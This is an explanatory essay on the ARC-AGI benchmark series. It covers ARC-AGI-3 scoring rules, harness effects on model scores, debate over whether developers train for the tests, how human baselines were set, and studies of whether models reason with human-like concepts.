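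The paper contradicts itself about how much credit a machine can earn for beating people. Its text caps the score for a level at 115%, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which raises the maximum to about 132% (1.15²). A machine that reaches the cap on the first four levels and needs twice the human number of actions on the fifth would score 85% for the game by the text and 96.5% by the formula. Under either rule, a machine can offset slowness on one level with speed on another, so it must complete every level to score 100% but need not match people on each one.

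Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a fixed set of examples did, because the player decides how much experience to collect and each action counts against its score. The test still doesn't measure the machine's prior knowledge.

### Low scores and what went wrong

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave AI's score at the March launch as 0.26%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models in the paper, scored 0.50%. On 55 games of five levels each, a model could get that score by completing the first level of about four games as efficiently as people and completing no other levels.

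ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. The foundation's staff wrote down a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model noticed what a control did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, the player must copy a target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had seen one control turn the container and another apply the paint, but it did not combine them and scored zero.

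The models also misidentified the games as well-known video games. GPT-5.5 identified ls20 as Breakout, an arcade game about knocking out bricks with a ball, and Tetris, Pong and Frogger came up in other runs. Chollet had treated extra knowledge as an unfair advantage in his 2019 test, but here it led the models to test the wrong ideas.

Winning a level could also mislead the models. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

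ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right theory but didn't act on it. In a game based on reflections, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect correctly, then considered whether it was playing one of four other games.

Scores rose sharply in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% on the 9th and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on the 24th. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that the test software had caused some of its model's difficulties.

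### Two harnesses, two scores

A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and passes on its actions. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the model could look back at no more than 42 screens.

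OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, known as compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

This finding complicates the replay study, because a model that keeps reopening a question may be bad at committing to an answer, or it may no longer have access to its reasons for settling the question. But ARC Prize had used a special mode to make GPT-5.5 explain its thinking in its replies. The model could still read those replies later, so lost memory probably doesn't fully explain the behavior.

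The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but these scores don't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol was better. OpenAI's figure is for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. With the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were available to every customer and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses designed around the test, such as the one Zeng, Wang and colleagues had used that month to solve nearly all the public games (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). He conceded that letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

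ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of setup:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. A model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the private reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and summarises long conversations.

The scores below, from ARC Prize, its leaderboard and Faisal, are for private games.

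| Model | Date | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison, and points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, an eightfold increase in two months, so better memory software cannot explain all of the improvement.

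The amount of reasoning made surprisingly little difference once Astra could keep it.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, probably because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game.

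Which score to use depends on the question. The Standard harness is the better choice for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. It reverses the order of the two leading models, putting Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But it mixes the ability to learn a game with the ability to write good notes for a reader who has forgotten everything else, and people taking the test didn't forget their reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game from scratch, and by that measure the best models pass.

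High scores on the grid puzzles did not reliably predict high scores on these games. On the leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did about equally well on the puzzles but scored 72.44% on the games. Differences in harness may account for some of this gap, but it suggests that the games require abilities the puzzles did not test, such as exploring or remembering what happened a hundred moves ago.

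### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game. In s5i5, where the player extends and turns coloured mechanisms, one plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note lists which cell to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra used one short line to record the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes of this kind, but none as precise or as dense.

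The notes suggest that Astra had overcome the most common failure in the spring replays. It turned observations such as "this button moves that thing" into general rules, then used them to work out a whole sequence of moves. In a separate trial, where it could write and run code, it built a small library of programs for a maze game. It started with one for finding paths, added others for combat and for predicting guards' movements, and wrote another to check its predictions against the screen.

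With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score reflects little of this lead, because the formula gives no extra credit beyond 1.15 times human efficiency.

Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that even a machine able to finish the games would need many more actions than people, because it would explore less cleverly. This remains true of programs that search by trial and error, such as StochasticGoose. The leading models, however, tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people do.

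In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, saw the shorthand as vindication. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and now a language model was writing them. He called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI could judge without knowing how the system works. That doubt is reasonable for open-ended tasks but weaker for the games themselves, since Astra completed almost every level of 55 games designed to differ from each other.

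### Small models without the internet

The competition version of the test is harder because entries must run offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won in December 2026 with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

An earlier Tufa entry, The Duck, won a halfway prize in June. ARC Prize describes it as a small language model that treats each game as a programming problem. The model receives the state of the game as Python variables, writes a few lines of code, takes an action and looks at the result. It can study the board as a picture, as a grid of text or through a tool that zooms in on one region. Tufa's team found that the model played worse with tools they had designed for it than when it improvised. Similarly, the third-place entry's best run had most of its optional components switched off.

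Frieder scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. The model tests a guess about the rules with a short series of actions, then writes the result to a file. The files list confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and remain available after the model's working memory fills up. The model's weights do not change while it learns a game, so everything it learns is in those files or in its recent history.

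These files serve much the same purpose as the Provider Adapter's preserved reasoning. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won the competition's first prize for papers, instead stored everything the model had seen and done and let it search the record with code. Three quite different groups got large gains by improving the model's memory of the game.

### The plan for ARC-AGI-4

By November 2026 five models had scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 using their own companies' memory features. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the player has to discover a goal that the game's designers chose in advance.

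The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will test invention, through tasks that require a new idea and not just the discovery of a rule someone else made up. These tasks will be harder to score. Every ARC test so far has had a right answer or a winning position that its designers knew beforehand, but if they already know the new idea, the machine is only rediscovering it. A test could instead score how well an invention works, for example by counting the steps a program needs to multiply matrices, but the designers would then have to show that search alone would not find the invention.

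## Were the puzzle tests beaten by the same means as chess and Go?

ARC Prize is preparing its fourth test since 2019, and some critics expect the series never to end. They argue that once any fixed test becomes famous, developers train their systems for it as they would for a game, so abstract puzzles were never fundamentally different from chess.

As with ARC, developers have to know roughly what a test contains before they can build a system for it, and this knowledge lets them prepare for the hidden questions. Once a high score brings prizes or customers, they train their systems on similar material, in quantities no person could manage. This produces skill at the test, as the work of chess programmers did.

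Hackett bases his version on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. He thinks Raven's matrices work on people because nobody builds people to solve them. ARC encourages developers to build what it is meant to detect, so he concludes that it works exactly as chess did in the early days of AI. He calls the games of ARC-AGI-3 "only a new costume". He also points out that NVARC won in 2025 largely by adding artificial training puzzles to the previous winner's method. He thinks NVARC was probably less intelligent than the previous winner by Chollet's definition, which penalises experience.

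Hackett wrote this before GPT-6 Astra passed ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, a reader commenting on Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter post about that model's 7.8% score, argued that developers always beat such tests the same way, by creating large sets of similar games and training on them. Two months later Astra scored 99.9%. The rapid rise doesn't show that the commenter was right about the cause.

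### Practising for a secret test

ARC puzzles suit mass practice because a computer can check the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a company could exploit this:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them, reasoning at length.
3. A program checks the answers and throws out the failures.
4. The company trains the model on the reasoning that succeeded, then starts again with the improved model.

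This loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, in which the network learned from the results of its own search. The loop can produce millions of puzzles, enough to include close matches for most of the hidden test puzzles.

With 100 basic operations, there are a million possible three-step rules and a trillion six-step ones. By a rough calculation, three million random puzzles, slightly fewer than the samples NVARC trained on, would include about 95% of the three-step rules, since 1 − *e*^(−3) is 0.95. They would include at most 0.0003% of the six-step rules. Training of this kind could therefore cover simple puzzles almost completely, but on more complicated ones the model would still have to combine steps in ways it had not practised.

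ARC Prize believes that leading models trained on large numbers of ARC-like tasks before solving ARC's first two versions. Its main published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's data files store each colour as a digit, and the prompt contained only digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching ARC's code. Someone who knew ARC's ten colours but not their numbers would guess both correctly one time in 90.

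This is good evidence that Gemini had learned from ARC material, but it shows little about how much that helped. The code is public, and knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's staff conceded that they could not tell whether the training was deliberate or measure its effect on the scores.

An experiment on a much smaller model gives some idea of the possible effect. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B play 200 puzzles based on 25 ARC-AGI-1 rules and trained it to imitate a stronger model's replies. They then froze its weights and tested it on 100 puzzles with rules it had not encountered. For each puzzle, it could ask for up to eight examples and make up to eight attempts.

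| Version of the model | New puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 19% |
| Untrained, with written advice on how to play | 22–33% |
| Trained on the 25 rules | 49% |

Part of the gain came from learning how to take the test. The untrained model answered 35% of the puzzles before asking for any examples, and the trained model never did this. But the advice alone helped much less than training, so the model probably also got better at finding rules. Training on 100 rules helped more than training on 50.

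The critics are therefore right that practice can raise scores on puzzles the developers have never seen. But the test used different rules from the practice puzzles, so the model had learned to solve unfamiliar ARC puzzles rather than memorized a stock of answers. The experiment did not test whether this ability worked on anything else.

ARC-AGI-1 was especially open to this kind of practice. Vakde, whose small network solved 44% of its public tasks, says that every concept in the public evaluation set also appears in the training set. The training tasks were meant to introduce all the core knowledge a solver would need, so developers could also use them to work out what to practise.

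### The Duke harness

People can also put their own intelligence into the harness, the software around a model. ARC Prize demonstrated the extreme case when it released a program that replays moves people had recorded and scores 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The human contribution is harder to see in other harnesses.

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses and gave them three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. ARC Prize then tested it with Claude Opus 4.6 on public games the team had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

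ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the screens, because it won TR87 once it had the right strategy. The result also shows how much a score can depend on people's design decisions. Anyone who saw only the 97.1% score would credit the model with an ability it did not show on its own.

The foundation also concluded that harnesses do well on games their builders have seen but not on others. This pair of results doesn't support that, because TR87 was not one of the three games the Duke team had been given. The harness carried over to an unfamiliar game, though not to every one. Its design was also less specialized than Deep Blue's chess knowledge, because keeping a full record and searching it with code could help with many kinds of work.

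The Duke researchers later isolated this idea. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, logged every move and every resulting screen, and gave the model a prompt of only about 30 lines. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games with the log and 24.0% without it. The tools for using the log mattered too:

| Tools GPT-5.5 could use on the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading only | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
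| The same, plus Python | 38.3% |
| The same, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

With the newer Claude Fable 5 and a higher move limit, the best of up to two runs per game averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games. That average requires a score of at least 35% on every game, including BP35, which alone cost $298 to run. Opus 4.6 had achieved nothing on BP35 with the earlier harness, so much of the improvement probably came from the stronger model.

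Companies have since got similar results with software they describe as general-purpose. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with a toolkit that developers use for ordinary products, and NVIDIA got 100% with the same model and its own agent system. If the toolkits contain nothing specific to ARC, these scores depend less on human puzzle-solving than those of a purpose-built harness. But both companies were advertising their software, and they presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private.

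High scores on public games are also weak evidence for any model released after March 2026, when the full public set came out. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that even if a game's name is hidden, a model may recognise the game from its screen or from how it responds.

Other critics think that excluding harnesses was the mistake. *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, compared the exclusion to forbidding models to reason in writing on ARC-AGI-1. It predicted that the games would become trivial once models learned to build their own harness as the first step of any task. Astra did much of this when it wrote its own programs for each game, in a trial that ARC Prize ran with the PRO-LONG harness. People did not design the game-specific tools in that trial, so any hidden preparation would have to be in the model's training.

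### Why practice explains ARC-AGI-3 less well

Astra scored 99.9% on private games that share few mechanisms with the public ones, so it is very unlikely to have memorised the solutions unless the private games leaked.

It does not rule out practice on a wide variety of small grid games. This could teach a model useful habits that people who have played many video games also have, such as trying each control once, noting what changed and looking for a goal. If those habits work on games that share little with the model's training, it has learned more than how to pass a particular test.

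Astra also has a wider range of uses than a chess program, which weakens the comparison between them. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model fills in online forms and writes software, and it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240.

Critics can reply that a rich company may have paid to train its model in many skills, one at a time. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize itself argued that reasoning models could automate any field where they had enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers, but remained tied to what they had trained on. Such a model could seem general until someone gave it a task from outside its training. The private games were meant to be such tasks, and the best models passed. That result counts against ARC Prize's earlier view unless the models' training included something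 very similar.

StochasticGoose's trial and error took about 14,000 actions for each level it completed. Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did, so it cannot have been trying things at random until something worked.

A model can still search without touching the game, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game itself. Fox and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 doing this in m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once. The model wrote a simulator of the maze from its observations, then ran a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. It found routes of more than 50 moves and scored 100% in all five runs, against an average of 34.2% without the log. Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness makes this a standard procedure. The model writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against past observations and uses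 it to plan.

Search therefore helped to beat these games, as it had helped to beat chess. MuZero came closest to this method because it also searched a model of the game that it had learned itself. But it trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, while GPT-5.5 had at most 500 actions to work out m0r0. Deep Blue and AlphaZero received the rules from their makers. The clearest difference from how machines won at chess is that those that passed ARC-AGI-3 had to find the rules from so little experience.

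### How narrow are the new systems?

The three complaints about chess and Go programs apply very differently to the systems that solved the puzzles.

| System | Does only one thing | Works in an unhuman way | Needed more practice than a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes for each copy | Partly | Yes |
| NVARC's 2025 solver | Yes: ARC puzzles | Yes: it adjusted its weights for each puzzle | Yes: 3.26 million puzzle samples |
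| GPT-6 Astra | No | Partly: its notes state rules and plans that people can follow, but much of its reasoning is hidden | Not during the game; unknown before it |

NVARC's solver is in the same category as the chess programs, and critics who say that ARC became another game are largely right about systems like it. The first complaint clearly doesn't apply to Astra. Whether the third does depends on what Astra was trained on before it was given the games.

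### What nobody outside the companies knows

OpenAI has disclosed the scale of Astra's training, but its announcement of the model does not list the puzzles or games in the training data. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company used more than 100,000 graphics processors, in its largest training run yet. OpenAI also said that other models had, for the first time, played a significant part in supervising the training. With these resources, the company could easily have generated and checked millions of small games, but that doesn't mean it did.

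The clue about Gemini's training data appeared in reasoning that ARC Prize could read. Astra's reasoning was hidden from the foundation in the run that scored 99.9%, so a similar clue could have gone unnoticed. The same question about training data applies to the Google and Anthropic models that later passed ARC-AGI-3.

The history of the series gives critics some support. Leading models finished before a new version appeared scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Later models improved quickly, as one would expect if companies had started training for the new format. But ARC Prize designs each version to be hard for existing AI, which partly explains the low initial scores, and the later models were also better at many other things.

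### What would settle the matter

Companies could disclose how many ARC-like puzzles and games each model was trained on. Better still, a company could train two copies of a model, one without such material, and compare their scores. Lenton and colleagues did something close to this with their small model, but repeating it with a model of Astra's size would be very expensive.

Testing finished models on new problems would be cheaper. OpenAI has done this in computer security, out of concern that models had learned about old software flaws during training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The scores may have fallen partly because the models had seen the older flaws in training, but the newer flaws may also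 have been harder to exploit. With puzzles, testers can check whether the new set is harder by giving both sets to people. If people do equally well on both, difficulty does not explain a machine's much lower score on the new set.

Different new tasks would answer different questions, as the expected results show.

| Explanation of the high scores | New games of the same kind | An unannounced kind of task |
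|---|---|---|
| The private games leaked | Low | Low |
| The model practised on similar games | High | Low |
| The model learns unfamiliar tasks well | High | High |

There is already some evidence for the middle column. Lenton and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 write 28 new games, deliberately unlike the public ones, and Opus 5.5 solved all 112 levels it played. This makes a leak seem less likely as an explanation. But the same model wrote and solved the games, and no person has played them, so they may be new only in ways that suit the model. The experiment also shows that a model can now write such games in bulk, as a company would need to do to mass-produce practice.

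Hackett himself described a suitable test for the last column. The organisers would guarantee that an average person could do the tasks and would supply as much training data as a person needs, but would reveal nothing else in advance. He called the idea ridiculous, partly because no developer could reasonably build a system for completely unknown tasks. His objection is fair for a contest between purpose-built solvers, but companies now release general-purpose models, and testers could give them such a test without modifying them. The organisers would have to choose tasks because people can do them, without first checking which ones the models fail.

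## How machine results compare with those of people

Anyone who picks test tasks because people can do them has to decide which people, and how many of them must succeed. In chess and Go, the standard was the best player in the world. The ARC tests compare machines with untrained members of the public, but the best-known human figures for these tests describe what a group of people can solve between them, which is far more than most members of the group can solve alone.

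### Human level on ARC-AGI-1

If the standard in chess had been a decent amateur instead of the champion, machines would have met it decades earlier. For the puzzles, the choice of which people to compare machines with also changes the dates, but by much less.

In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them $10 each. Most participants received five random tasks and had three attempts at each, the number allowed by Chollet's original rules. About ten people tried each evaluation task.

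On average, people solved 64.2% of the evaluation tasks (47.8% at the first attempt) and 76.2% of the easier training tasks. A third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter left before finishing, so the true evaluation average could be between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how they would have done. Better pay might have raised the average.

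Of the tasks, 98.8% were solved by at least one person. LeGris and colleagues proposed this figure as a goal for AI, comparing it to the expert play that had been the threshold in chess and Go. The comparison is imperfect, because a chess champion is one person, whereas the 98.8% combines the successes of about ten people per task.

When o3 scored up to 87.5% in December 2024, Chollet and colleagues wrote that it had passed the "nominal human baseline" for the first time, but they did not say which figure they meant. Two people who had checked the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

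| Standard for ARC-AGI-1 | Score needed | When a machine reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average internet worker, two attempts | 60.2% | 2024: a system scored 62.8% |
| Prize mark | 85% | December 2024: o3 scored 87.5% |
| At least one of about ten people, two attempts | 97.8% | By November 2026: several models scored 98.5% |
| The better of the two original testers | 98% | By November 2026: the same models |

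These comparisons are rough because the scores come from different sets of tasks. The internet workers and the 62.8% system did the public tasks, the two testers did the private ones, and o3 and the 2026 models did the semi-private ones. Even so, machines went from the level of an average person to the level of a good panel in about two years.

### What "100% solvable" means

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues ran their own study of human performance because earlier studies had differed in pay, time limits and software. They brought 407 people to a conference room for 90-minute sessions and paid them $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task solved. Participants solved 62% of the 13,405 test grids they attempted. Their performance had no clear relation to their jobs or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles, whereas practice matters a great deal in chess.

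The researchers kept a task in ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. On the tasks they kept, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% counted by task. When ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, it means at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. The best models passed the average person's score between December 2025 and June 2026, but none has solved every task.

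*ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar rule. Ten people tried each candidate game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Otherwise they revised or dropped it. In all, 486 people tried 414 games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game, with a limit of 30 minutes.

A rule like this lets through many games that most people fail. Suppose each of ten players has a 40% chance of finishing a game. The chance that at least two of them finish it is

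1 − 0.6^10 − 10 × 0.4 × 0.6^9 ≈ 0.95

so the game would almost certainly qualify, although a typical player would fail it. Even a game that only one player in five can finish would qualify 62% of the time.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players finished the game in 145 of those plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried BP35 did. ARC Prize excluded people who rushed through the games and abandoned the difficult ones, which probably raised the human success rate somewhat.

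### The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3

A machine's score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on how many actions people needed. ARC Prize had collected action counts from players of its 2025 preview but decided not to use them because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in.

ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. This gave luck too much influence. On at least one level, players could not tell which early choice was right, and the wrong one made the lowest action counts impossible however well they played afterwards. A player could also beat the baseline on nearly every level and still score below 100% because of one poor level. ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

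The median covers only people who completed the level. If four or five people did, the baseline is the third-best result. Only two of the 14 players completed the last level of BP35, so the baseline there is the slower of their two results. A machine that scores 100% therefore plays about as efficiently as a typical successful person in every game. Hardly anyone could match that, since people failed to finish most of the games they tried.

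The results for ft09, a public game with six levels, show how far below 100% an average player would be. Four of the ten people who tried it finished. The others completed three levels, two, two, one, none and none. Under the limit for unfinished games, three levels out of six can earn at most (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. Two levels can earn 14%, and one level 5%. The ten players' average therefore could not exceed

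(4 × 100 + 29 + 14 + 14 + 5 + 0 + 0) / 10 ≈ 46%

however few actions they used.

If the private games resemble ft09 in this respect, GPT-6 Astra had already beaten the average person when it scored 62.7% on the Standard harness in September 2026. *Tycho* (2026) gives the highest verified score on that harness for models released up to June as 1.52%, so machines would have gone from near zero to better than the average person in about three months. With OpenAI's own memory features, Astra also usually needed fewer actions than the baseline. People were still far cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game.

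Other tests set the human level differently. *VISTA* (2026) describes the human results for three benchmarks of games and visual puzzles. The results came from two graduate students in computer science for GameWorld, 106 people recruited online for AI GameStore, and 16 adults with university degrees for BabyVision. A claim that a machine has reached "human level" could therefore mean something different on each benchmark.

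### ConceptARC and the rules behind the answers

A machine can match people's scores without solving the puzzles as they do. In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Vikram Odouard and Melanie Mitchell, the co-creator of Copycat, published ConceptARC to examine this. It groups simple ARC-style tasks under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test grids per task. Someone who understands a concept should be able to apply it in all ten tasks, so a program that succeeds on only a few probably relies on something other than the concept. People did far better than the programs of the time.

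By 2025 reasoning models were getting about as many ConceptARC grids right as people did. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three of the models to state the rule they had found as well as draw the answer. The researchers sorted the rules by hand and found some that used the concept the designers intended, some that fitted the examples in another way, and some that did not fit the examples.

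In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a stack. A human participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the arbitrary number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

The table shows how often each solver drew the right grid and what kind of rule the solver gave with it. The models received the grids as digits and could run Python code.

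| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Other rule that fits | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 9% of people's. The human figure leaves out the 19% of people's right answers whose rules the researchers could not classify. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

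A model might not have used the rule it stated, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, the model's grid followed from that rule. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people saw coloured pictures while the models received digits. People given digits might take the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that companies and ARC Prize used the digit format when they presented high scores as evidence of human-like reasoning, so it is fair to examine how models reason in that format.

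The models did much worse when they saw pictures instead of digits, but they got the rule right more often than the answer. With Python available, o3 drew the right grid 29.2% of the time and stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. Its score on pictures therefore understated its capacity for abstraction, whereas its score on digits had overstated it.

The researchers also ran a small test on ARC's public tasks, replacing each digit with a punctuation mark, which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that the model relied too heavily on the digits it saw in training. Some of the drop may instead come from how language models split up text, since they can group neighbouring punctuation marks into a single unit.

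### Newer models

The closest follow-up on models from 2026 asks whether they can use a rule in more than one way. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models the examples from each ARC-AGI-1 training task, then set them five further problems:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- say which of five new grid pairs follow it;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
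- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks in the usual format but passed all five problems on only 21% to 58% of them. The models also ranked differently in the new format. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score in the usual format, 63.4%, but passed all five problems about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 87.6%. On 50 new tasks that the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five problems more than 8% of the time.

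Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 80% chance of passing each problem would pass all five only about a third of the time. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning settings. Most importantly, the researchers did not measure how often ordinary people pass all five, and a person who draws one grid correctly may not be able to do the rest either.

Some of the models' errors are hard to explain as a failure to find the rule, because the models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then answered another problem in a way that contradicted it. A person who could state a rule that precisely would probably make fewer such mistakes, though people make careless errors too.

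Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for similar inconsistency by giving each task ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. They generated 1,600 new tasks from the original 16 concepts and tested models that anyone can download on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. Unclear puzzles can't explain most of the failures, because in 69% of tasks at least one model solved each of the ten grids.

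They also examined the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a puzzle. If these numbers are similar for two puzzles, the model is treating the puzzles as alike in some respect. In Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, were closer to each other than to puzzles with different operations 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure hardly changed when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, it was lower, at 64.5%.

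This is some evidence that the model forms notions that apply across many puzzles, though they correspond more closely to operations than to concepts like "inside". Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses these notions to find its answers. Neither follow-up included GPT-6 Astra or the other models that passed ARC-AGI-3, so the best current systems may be more consistent.

### Does it matter if the route is unhuman?

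Mitchell and her colleagues argue that human-like concepts help a system to generalise. For example, the idea of a top object applies to any stack, whatever its colours or size, while a rule about colour numbers works only if someone has numbered the colours. They also think people need to understand a system's reasoning to work with it. However, they accept that non-human methods can be useful for finding patterns in scientific data that people have missed.

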